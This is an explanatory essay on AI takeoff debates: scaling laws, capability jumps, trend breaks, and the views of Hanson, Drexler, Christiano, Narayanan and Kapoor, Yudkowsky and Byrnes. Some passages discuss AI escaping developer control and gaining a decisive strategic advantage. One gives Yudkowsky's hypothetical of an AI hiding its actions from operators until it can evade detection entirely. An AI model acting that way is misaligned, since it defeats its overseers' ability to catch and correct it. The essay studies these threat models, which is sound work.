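# Frontier AI development as routine engineering, and whether jumps in ability can be predicted

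## What "routine engineering" and "capability jump" mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These developers have become fairly good at forecasting, before they train a model, how well it will predict text. People disagree about whether anyone can forecast what the model will be able to do, and about whether a single new model could improve so much on the last one that the companies, software and institutions around it could not cope. Part of the disagreement is about words, because both sides use "routine" and "jump" to mean several different things.

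### How developers make a frontier model

Development begins with pretraining. The developer takes a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and sets the weights at random. Greene (2026) describes the training loop in *Compression and Intelligence*. At each point in a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program scores how much probability the network gave the actual next token, adjusts the weights slightly to make the true text more likely, and moves on to more text. The network learns whatever helps it predict the next token, without anyone programming in subjects such as grammar or chemistry.

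The score in that loop is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives a one-line example: show the model "I really like", look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 on that token, a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30, and certainty gives zero. Averaging over all T tokens of a text yields

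loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Developers compute this loss on text they kept out of training, so that a model can't lower it by memorising the training text. The loss is also called "cross-entropy" or "log-perplexity". Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, turns it into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards outputs that score well. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants, and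 that pretraining loss does not depend on it.

Developers can also use more computing power when the model answers. Reasoning models do this by writing out a chain of thought before they reply, and a longer chain takes more computing power. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) dates OpenAI's confidence in this approach to mid-2023, when a project named RLSlow produced the first results suggesting that the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. The harness, which is the software that runs the model, also matters. *Simon Willison's Weblog* (Willison, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, for $26,000 with the benchmark's default harness. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

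Two systems can have the same pretraining loss and very different abilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and reasoning, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

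### Three claims inside "routine engineering"

Someone who calls frontier development routine may mean that developers can repeat the process without failure, that they can forecast the result, or that the next model needs no new ideas. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

A claim that training is repeatable should specify the model size, because a developer may succeed reliably at one size and fail at the next. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, treats it as common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the spring of 2026. A forum comment is weak evidence by itself, but Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. If the comment is right, one of the best-funded developers in the field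 could reliably train models at the old size but could not get the next size to work.

How well AI progress can be predicted depends on what is being predicted. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that predict loss from a model's size, data and computing power, and Kaplan says loss can also forecast a model's strength after pretraining. This leaves out the effect of post-training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) studied reasoning models with published weights. Among models with the same loss, capability scores still rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). A perfect forecast of loss would therefore have missed roughly half of that trend, and it would not have shown which particular abilities to expect. When OpenAI published its loss figures, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that nobody on Earth had predicted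 which capabilities would appear at which level.

The boldest claim is that no new ideas are needed, and it is hard to reconcile with what developers report about their own work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the culmination of a two-year research effort, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Reasoning models were a new idea too. The network architecture has changed rather little, though. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes the history of language models since GPT-2 (2019) as one of changes in training objectives, data and scale, with architecture mostly secondary. Development therefore looks more routine when judged by architecture than by training.

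Historians of technology have a better pair of terms for this, normal and radical design, which the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti distinguishes in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In normal design, the engineer knows at the outset how the device works and what its customary features are, and has good reason to expect that a design with those features will succeed. Before the jet age, for example, the designer of an aircraft engine took for granted a petrol-fuelled, four-stroke piston engine, with the cylinders in a ring if it was air-cooled and in rows if it was liquid-cooled. The designer then worked on cutting weight or fuel consumption, or raising power. In radical design, the engineer largely does not know how to arrange the device, or even how it works, and cannot presume that it will work at all. The pioneers of the turbojet were in this position.

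Vincenti warns against reading "normal" as "routine and deductive". Normal design can require a good deal of invention, and the distinction is hard to draw at middle levels of novelty. So something like the first claim (it will probably work) applies to normal design, but the third (it needs no new ideas) may not.

Frontier models only partly fit Vincenti's scheme. A larger network of a familiar type, trained on more text, has the usual features and is expected to work, but Vincenti's normal designer also understands how the device works. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writes that developers harness the intelligence that comes out of training a predictor more than they design a model's abilities, a process he calls simpler and "less interpretable" than conventional software. Nobody can say what each weight in a frontier model is for, as the designer of a piston engine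 could for each valve. This is probably the best reason to doubt that experience with other kinds of normal design carries over to frontier models. Reasoning models belong somewhere in Vincenti's middle levels, since they apply a new training method to an old kind of network.

### Jumps, discontinuities and trend breaks

Suppose an index of what the best model can do has risen by 10 points a year for a long time and now stands at 100. One developer makes the best models and releases one model a year. The table shows three ways this could continue.

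| Year | The old trend continues | One model adds 50 points | The rate doubles to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 160 | 130 |
| 3 | 130 | 170 | 150 |
| 4 | 140 | 180 | 170 |
| 5 | 150 | 190 | 190 |
| 6 | 160 | 200 | 210 |

A capability jump is a large gain from one model to the next. If 10 points is enough to change what people can do with the index's best model, then even the old trend consists of jumps, because the best score rises only when a new model is released. A developer who waited five years between releases would make a jump of 50 points while staying on the trend. A small gain on the index can also make a large difference in use. Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were only incrementally better than their predecessors but had crossed "an invisible capability line" that put many harder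 coding problems within reach.

A discontinuity is a departure from the trend, however large or small the gap between one model and the next. The research group AI Impacts, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), measures it in years by dividing the gain by the past rate of progress and subtracting the time that has passed. The model that gained 50 points in one year made five years of progress, so it arrived four years early. AI Impacts notes only discontinuities of more than ten years, which at this rate would take a gain of more than 110 points in a single year. That threshold suits a survey that includes ships, bridges and cathedrals over several centuries. It may be too high for AI, where four years is a long time. Competitors who kept to the old rate would not reach 160 points until year 6.

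When the rate doubles, no single model stands out. By the same arithmetic, the first model after the change is a year early, which an observer could easily mistake for noise. Yet this trend break matches the 50-point leap in year 5 and exceeds it in year 6. Real series contain such breaks. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist points to one in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The slope of the index's frontier roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, as reasoning models came in, and was roughly constant before and after. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted another break to OpenAI's loss figures, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

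A single event can bring both a sudden jump and faster progress afterward. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft beat the airspeed record by what AI Impacts counts as 19 years' worth of progress, and the record's average growth then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour per year.

Writers who agree on the data can still disagree about whether progress was discontinuous, because they define the word differently. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* applies it to a sudden step in the rate of progress as well as to a step in capability. The doubling in the table would therefore count as discontinuous under the essay's definition but not under AI Impacts' definition.

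Speed and continuity are separate. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, treats continuity as a measure of surprise: very fast progress can be continuous if it follows a pattern that people could have extrapolated, and slow progress can be discontinuous. If the yearly gain on the index grows by a fifth each year, from 10 points to 12, then 14.4, and so on, the index gains 62 points in the eleventh year. That is more than the 50-point leap, but it follows the pattern of earlier years. If an index instead rises by one point a year and then gains 15 in a single year, it reaches that level 14 years early. That is a discontinuity even by AI Impacts' standard, though the gain is smaller than the accelerating index makes in its fourth year.

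### The ecosystem and what could threaten it

A model is the product of an ecosystem and becomes part of it. Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) describes OpenAI's part as a system of data centres, chips, models, a developer platform and products, in which better models bring more use and the signals from that use help the company improve the rest. The ecosystem also includes rival developers and their models, the software that everyone runs, the institutions that make and enforce rules, and the defenders who find and repair security holes.

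To say that a model threatens all this could mean that it ruins its maker's competitors or gives its maker a lead they can never close. The threat could also be more political. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists a "decisive strategic advantage" for one party, a lead big enough to let it get its way against everyone else, as a possible result of a large discontinuity. Or it could mean that the model acts against its developers and escapes their control.

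Security is different because the lead that matters is the one over defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that such a model can help defenders find weaknesses faster but also makes those weaknesses easier to exploit. A model one month ahead of its rivals could do serious damage if defenders need a year to fix the weaknesses it finds. Even without any lead, *Takeoff* warns, one flaw can affect most models at once if they share a design.

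There are three views of how AI will progress. On the gradual view, progress comes from many small improvements spread over many developers, so no model will get far ahead of the rest of the field. On the leap view, which Yudkowsky set out in 2008, AI that improves itself or crosses some threshold of generality could gain so much ability so suddenly that nothing around it could keep it in check. On the smooth-but-fast view, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano has defended, each model will be only somewhat better than the last, but the pace of improvement will keep rising until the world has changed enormously within a few years.

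## The view that progress is gradual and no model will leap ahead

People who hold the gradual view disagree about how fast AI will change the world, among other things, but they agree that no model or developer will get far ahead of the rest. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, bases this on how innovation has usually worked, and the engineer Eric Drexler bases it on how people build and use AI systems. Christiano asks what a rival could have built shortly before the model that is supposed to leap ahead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point to how long people take to put a new technology to use.

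### Big discoveries and small ones

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" when most of it comes from a few large advances. A team that makes a big enough advance can jump ahead of its rivals, but this is hard when progress comes from hundreds of minor discoveries, because its rivals are making hundreds of their own.

In a toy model, two equally good teams each average one year's worth of progress per year, from discoveries that arrive at random. After one year, the typical gap between them (one standard deviation) is about 1.4 years of progress if every discovery is worth a whole year, but only about seven weeks if every discovery is worth a hundredth of a year. In general, the gap is √(2/k) years, where k is the average number of discoveries per team per year. It would be smaller if the teams copied each other's discoveries.

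In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson gives evidence that progress comes mostly in small steps. The most-cited papers in a field collect a fairly small share of all its citations, and the distribution looks much the same in every field, so AI research doesn't seem unusually dependent on large advances. Studies of innovation in general find many small improvements and an occasional larger one. Hanson also recalls a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps in speed or energy efficiency make up a small part of the total gain. Large ideas usually need many small ones before they work, which makes progress smoother still.

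The citation evidence is the weakest of these. Hanson grants that citations might miss some deeper difference between fields. If researchers cite a paper according to its rank within the field rather than the size of its advance, every field will show the same citation pattern, no matter how lumpy its progress is.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a large advance, but Hanson considers it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computer innovation. Earlier waves of excitement about AI had also been based on impressive demonstrations.

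Hanson used this to forecast when human-level AI would arrive. If it depended on a single discovery with an average wait of 200 years, it would have a half-percent chance of arriving in any given year. If it depends on many small steps, it will take perhaps 10% more or less than the average, as a hundred equal steps in a row would. Experienced researchers thought human-level AI was still distant, so Hanson expected it to take at least a century. That now looks far too long. His forecast assumed a steady pace as well as small steps, and the pace has not been steady. The argument that no team will get far ahead can still hold, because small steps can also come quickly.

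A more serious problem is that small steps may not produce smooth results. *Lumpiness*, an entry on a personal wiki, describes a scenario in which AI needs many small insights, most of which barely improve it. Then one more small insight acts like a missing gear, and the AI suddenly gets much better. The toy calculation fails here because it assumes that each discovery adds its own share of progress.

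Hanson argues that intelligence has no single missing piece because it is a large collection of tools, none of them fully general, with most of the value in the more specific ones. He told AI Impacts that his view could change if there were evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, or of big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. Reasoning models are a fair candidate for such an innovation, but they brought a break in the trend rather than a single step that left everyone else far behind.

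### How the predictions of 2008 fared

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about these questions on a shared blog in 2008 and again in person in 2011. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) ("foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion in one AI's ability), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went through about 700 pages of the debate for predictions that could be checked against later events. 1a3orn scored each one by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened.

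| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn's call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI or computer emulations of scanned human brains come first? | Emulations, narrowly | AI | Yudkowsky |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI project help the others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
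| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Yes | Much less, with the right architecture | Unclear |
| Will AI come from a handful of big insights? | No, from many small ones | Yes, perhaps ten | Depends on the reading |

Overall, 1a3orn thought Hanson had done a little better, and that reasonable readers could judge the result as anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson.

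The points Hanson won bear directly on whether one team can get far ahead of the others. The computing power used in machine learning doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and that growth accounted for most of the gains. Yudkowsky had instead estimated that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's, in which case a few people in a basement might have overtaken the world with a clever program. Developers also converged on one architecture, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text.

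Some readers disputed the calls in the comments. One would have given Yudkowsky both questions about sharing, arguing that language models can't really exchange knowledge except when one trains on another's output, and that developers mostly retrain their systems without reusing anything. Another gave Yudkowsky the advantage on short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson the advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. This split is probably fairer than naming one winner. Generality makes a leap easier to imagine, since one improvement can help with everything, but the need for huge investment makes it harder for an unknown team to make one.

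These predictions don't test the leap itself, which Yudkowsky expected at a later stage, but they do favour Hanson's method of relying on economic ideas that had already made good predictions elsewhere.

### Many services or one agent

Even if each discovery is small, a single system might accumulate so many that it could do everything. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that AI doesn't need to take this form. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks, or provide services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can come to do that work too. On this account, AI then speeds up AI development until there are services for practically any task, including developing new services.

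Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts that a software feedback loop could lead to an explosion of ability. In his account, the loop runs through many separate tools for jobs such as designing and testing systems, and no tool has to rewrite itself. An agent that pursues goals is one of many products these tools could make. He argues that by the time someone could easily build a strongly self-modifying agent, everyone else would probably already have services of superhuman ability. The agent would then have little to offer its makers, and the rest of the world would have considerable defences against it.

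In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), a response to Drexler, Hanson points out that Drexler is writing about the lumpiness of tasks, not of innovation. Innovation is lumpy if single discoveries bring large improvements. Tasks are lumpy if one system has to do many of them because splitting the work would be much less efficient. Either can occur without the other. One new training method might greatly improve translators, search engines and route planners while they remained separate products, or one large model might do all of those jobs and improve through hundreds of small changes. Language models have mostly followed the second pattern. 1a3orn notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little things.

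Critics doubted from the start that tasks would stay separate. Hanson quotes the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who expected specialised services to come first but thought that a single agent would then outperform them at most tasks. Shah took the lesson of deep learning to be that a system trained as a whole beats one that people assemble from designed parts. Another critic argued that if many services need the same faculties, it is more efficient to merge them. Peter McCluskey, who was more sympathetic, worried that keeping people involved would cause delays. If people had to check each piece of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might come hours or months later than from a unified agent, and that could tempt someone to build the agent.

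Hanson answers with the economics of firms. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and these to merge into a few giants. Most scholars today don't expect this even of unregulated firms. A company gains by doing a job itself when the job needs close coordination with its other decisions, or when a contract for it would be hard to write. Otherwise it usually does better to buy from outsiders. Hanson expects similar limits on AI systems, and adds that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

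So far the critics have been closer to right about the models. A single model now writes code, solves science problems and chats with customers, and Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that language models had turned out very differently from anything in the 2019 report. Drexler's picture better fits how people use the models. They give copies of a model separate, limited jobs, and the report had already argued that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still do a narrow task. But if thousands of services depend on one model, a better model can improve all of them at once, which weakens the protection that separate services were supposed to give. The report itself warned that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

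### The slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument allows for very general AI. Its short form, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, has two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so the worse version will come first. The second is that a somewhat worse version of a world-changing AI would have almost as big an impact. Weaker models would therefore have transformed the world before the better model arrived, and it would not face today's institutions and defences.

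The longer essay, *Takeoff speeds* (2018), explains why someone would build the worse version. If a developer can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier, half that sum would almost certainly have bought an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and six months of absurd profits. Investors don't usually pass up such an opportunity. When many people compete to improve something, they build the intermediate versions that a newcomer would have to skip to leap ahead. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage before he and Christiano discussed it in 2021.

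Christiano also proposed a test, under which the transition to powerful AI is a "slow takeoff" if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

Suppose the growth rate doubles every year, from 3% to 6, 12, 24 and then 48%. Output grows to 2.18 times its size over the last four of those years, before growth reaches 96%, so this counts as a slow takeoff. If the growth rate triples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins early in the year of 81% growth, when output has risen by only about 60% over the previous four years, so this counts as a fast takeoff. Even the slow takeoff would be a greater upheaval than the Industrial Revolution. Christiano is only moderately confident that takeoff will be slow, and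 Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three.

Christiano thinks the argument for gradual progress has a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and that the best case against it comes from evolution. Chimpanzees are in some sense only slightly worse than humans, but they have far less effect on the world. If the last AI before a great one is like a chimpanzee in this respect, experience with it won't have prepared anyone for its successor.

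Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve abilities that had barely been selected for. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales will leap when it sets one up, but few companies that care about profit would go years without one. AI developers do care about usefulness, so they should make such gains as soon as they can. Yudkowsky answers that evolution's accident still proves that small changes in design can open up many abilities at once.

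The reply works better for post-training than for pretraining, where useful abilities are a by-product of better prediction. An ability that nobody is directly training for is in roughly the same position as scientific ability in chimpanzees, which evolution wasn't selecting for. Developers can test for such abilities and then train them further, which evolution couldn't do, but they may not discover one until a model is already fairly good at it.

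One problem with the test is that it measures what people do with AI as well as what AI can do. Yudkowsky expects regulation to hold back economic growth even if ability rises smoothly. An AI that can drive a car adds little to output while the law keeps it off the road, but regulation wouldn't stop an AI from attacking people. Christiano answers that deployment will speed up gradually, with models of intermediate ability taking an intermediate amount of time to deploy. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, though, the test could indicate a fast takeoff without any jump in ability. Another problem is that the test can't confirm a fast takeoff until output has already doubled within a year.

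### Slow adoption as a buffer

Slow adoption would spoil Christiano's test, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) find it reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they use "normal" broadly enough to include electricity and the internet. They offer the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat it. They reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species.

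Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about speed divides the history of a technology into stages, each of which takes time. In Narayanan's slides, which share the title of the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, invention produces methods such as language models, and innovation turns these into products such as an AI code editor. Diffusion follows, as individuals start to make simple apps with AI and people later adapt to what it makes possible. In the newsletter of the same name, Kapoor and Narayanan list some of the "speed limits": companies have to build products, organisations have to change how they work, and everyone has to deal with regulation.

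Slow adoption could spread out the effects of a jump in ability, even if the other arguments fail to rule one out. If a model gained 50 points at once on some index of ability, and organisations put that gain to use evenly over ten years, the ability in actual use would rise by only five points a year. Workers, competitors and lawmakers would experience gradual change despite the jump on the index.

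The economic evidence so far supports the claim about adoption, though it can't show what a much larger jump in ability would do. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan described the journalist Derek Thompson as agreeing with them about labour markets. American growth had been average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate.

The newsletter also gives an example of how far a demonstration can be from a product. Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google released neither the code nor the logs. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors still counted the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

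Attackers can skip most of these stages. Someone who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need to retrain the staff or persuade a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and they base their case about misuse on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. Thompson disagrees with them, arguing that new abilities can surprise even the developers and that this justifies extraordinary measures, such as limits on which models companies may release.

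Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such limits would not hold for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and adversaries can match the best models within months. They would rather make society more resilient by spreading defences widely, so that safety doesn't depend on a single chokepoint. They also see some value in testing models before release, if it gives defenders time to prepare.

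The weak point is that somebody has to build these defences, whereas slow adoption may happen by default. Kapoor and Narayanan write that governments have been reluctant to invest in them, which they blame partly on sclerosis in the US federal government. The buffer is also smallest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model for their own research without waiting for customers or, in most cases, for a regulator.

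## The view that one model could leap ahead

Someone can agree with Hanson that most discoveries are small, and with Christiano that worse versions of a technology come first, and still expect one model to leap ahead. This view has three premises. AI's abilities can cross a threshold even while the ideas and resources that go into it grow smoothly. A single missing piece may be all that keeps a system below that threshold. And whoever crosses it first may gain a lead that rivals and defenders can't close in time.

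### How smooth progress could produce a leap

Suppose that running a company takes five faculties, including long-term memory, and that an AI runs companies only as well as its weakest faculty allows. If it scores 90 out of 100 on four of them and 10 on memory, it runs companies at level 10. If a developer then raises its memory score to 90, it runs companies at level 90. Its average score rises only from 74 to 90, so the release would look fairly ordinary on an index that averages benchmarks.

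The leap is smaller if strong abilities can make up for weak ones. For example, an AI with a poor memory might keep good notes, and companies would then find some use for it long before anyone fixed its memory.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), answers its title question with "Probably." Yudkowsky and Soares think any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece, such as long-term memory or continuous learning. They don't claim to know how near a threshold is. Crossing one might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and a decade of research. They compare AI to a nuclear chain reaction, which keeps growing once each neutron produces, on average, slightly more than one other.

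A threshold can also lie in the world around the AI. In the 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators. It would have good reason to behave, because they would catch it. If it became able to hide everything, it could misbehave without being caught, so a small gain in ability would completely change its behaviour.

Christiano's argument assumes that a somewhat worse AI would have almost as much impact as a better one. Yudkowsky replied that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact, and asked where to find the earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's value. This challenge is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky compares ideas, while Christiano's argument is about how well a product performs. A shop with most of Amazon's ideas might perform far worse than Amazon.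 The likelihood of a leap depends on whether anyone can build a system of intermediate ability, and on how long it stays the best available.

The leader's margin depends on how fast it improves after crossing the threshold. A rival six months behind normally lacks six months of ordinary progress. But if the leader goes from useless to far beyond human ability in a year, those six months could account for most of that gain.

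### What humans gained over chimpanzees

The main evidence for thresholds in intelligence is that humans seem to have crossed one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The human brain is three or four times larger, with some different wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, but it has no extra module for engineering. Although our ancestors' brains grew gradually, humans are the only apes that have reached the Moon.

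In 2021 Yudkowsky concluded from this that some modest changes to a chimpanzee-like mind must open up many fields at once, so that you can "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He argued that natural selection works by adding genes, and that not too many of them separate humans from chimpanzees. Evolution selected human brains for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains turned out to be general enough for the chemistry, physics and metallurgy of a nuclear plant.

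Christiano had already answered the human example in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness, whereas developers are. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures argument" and says it has received too little scrutiny given its influence.

In the same 2018 essay, Christiano also argued that the human example is only limited evidence for leaps. Suppose someone thinks that even if intelligence improves smoothly when people aim for it, evolution, which selected for different things, had a one-in-three chance of producing the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The gap is then at most three times as likely if intelligence naturally comes in leaps as if it improves smoothly. Someone who initially gave leaps a 20% chance should therefore raise that to no more than 43%.

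The limit depends on the one-in-three figure. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that theories that explain away the few contrary observations often deserve little credence in advance. If the figure were one in twenty, the same person's limit would be 83%. Neither of them offered a way to measure the figure, so the calculation clarifies the disagreement but does little to settle it.

Yudkowsky conceded that generality should arrive along a somewhat different path when people are trying to achieve it. But evolution never produced a creature that was 95% as general as humans and had a tenth of their impact, and he attributed this to how minds work rather than to what evolution was selecting for.

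A reply to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that some simple changes would clearly have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, since humans would not have evolved otherwise. It adds that nobody has established whether human designers would overlook changes of that kind in AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge another weak point in the analogy. Language and science may have been the thresholds for humans, but AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. Pretraining gives a model much of what humans produced after their leap, so the model may never have to make the same leap.

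Coding offers a partial test. When Yudkowsky and Christiano talked in September 2021, OpenAI had recently released Codex, an early model for writing code. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano called it a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful, and expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants". He thought the key question about any ability was whether developers would build the first version before or after it could have an enormous effect, and he expected somewhat before.

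Coding progressed roughly this way. It took more than four years to get from Codex to the agents of early 2026, and people used many intermediate versions. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the host, a lifelong programmer, says he can now describe a change to an AI faster than he can open the file and read his own code. But coding is a favourable case for Christiano's view, because AI companies have spent heavily on making models better at it.

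Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster if AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses humans, however long that takes. Evidence of smooth progress therefore counts against a leap but not against the central argument of their book. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one would leave people less time to respond.

### A new kind of AI with little warning

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, expects a leap to come from a different kind of AI than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and someone will eventually find.

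Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. He regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million units, whose design is simple enough to fit in the genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could learn from scratch to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that went into language models in 2022. He thinks it might take up to 30 person-years of research to get from the first clearly impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than people at figuring out essentially anything. He expects this to take at most two years, and possibly only a single training run. In the AI 2027 scenario,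 which extrapolates from language models, AI systems do millions of person-years of research to make the same progress. Byrnes thinks the new method for building brain-like AI will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years.

The lack of warning comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. A language model gets much of its ability by imitating human text, which makes it useful early but, in Byrnes's view, limits how far it can go beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to develop its abilities on its own, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Any obstacle that could keep it from reaching superintelligence would probably also keep it from doing things that language models can't, so most of the work toward superintelligence would be done by the time it attracted attention.

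Christiano would answer that AI's advantages, such as greater speed and ease of copying, should arrive early and make up for its weaknesses, which would make progress smoother. Byrnes replies that smooth progress would need a bottleneck that lets AI do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he can't see what that would be.

Byrnes argues that a small team that built superintelligence first could gain an enormous lead. He uses the term "free energy" for opportunities that nobody has yet exploited, such as unsecured computers and untapped ways of making money. A superintelligence could exploit far more of these than people can. He argues that spreading weaker AI widely wouldn't use them up, because a later system could outbid or overpower the weaker ones. He doesn't think splitting the progress to superintelligence into three or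 five steps would help either, since at least one step would still be big enough for the new system to overwhelm all the earlier ones.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Byrnes, doubts that the new method would need so little computing power at first. In his view, early versions would be inefficient, and the first useful ones would run on huge clusters. He expects someone with far more computing power to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine an early version with language models, which would make it part of the existing trend.

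Greenblatt adds that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but developing it took many years of research. Computer programs also took years to pass through the range of human ability in chess and Go. From the learning curve of one version of AlphaGo, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. A system that starts on a single card might therefore need only a few hundred cards, while one that starts on the largest cluster in the world could require years of construction.

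Another objection is that evolution can keep only changes that are useful at the time. The brain should therefore consist of many innovations that each helped when they appeared, and an AI with half of them should already be useful. A different commenter points out that engineers could copy the parts in another order. People developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

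The steam engine analogy shows how a leap could happen, but it applies only if researchers copy the brain. If they reinvent its methods by trial and error, they will tend to keep whatever works, as evolution did, and Greenblatt's expectation seems more plausible.

Byrnes cited the Riemann hypothesis to show that a simple solution can stay hidden for a long time. This problem about prime numbers was still open in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize. An AI-assisted proof appeared in November 2026, which supports the claim that a solution may exist long before anyone finds it but counts against Byrnes's low estimate of what current AI can do in unfamiliar areas.

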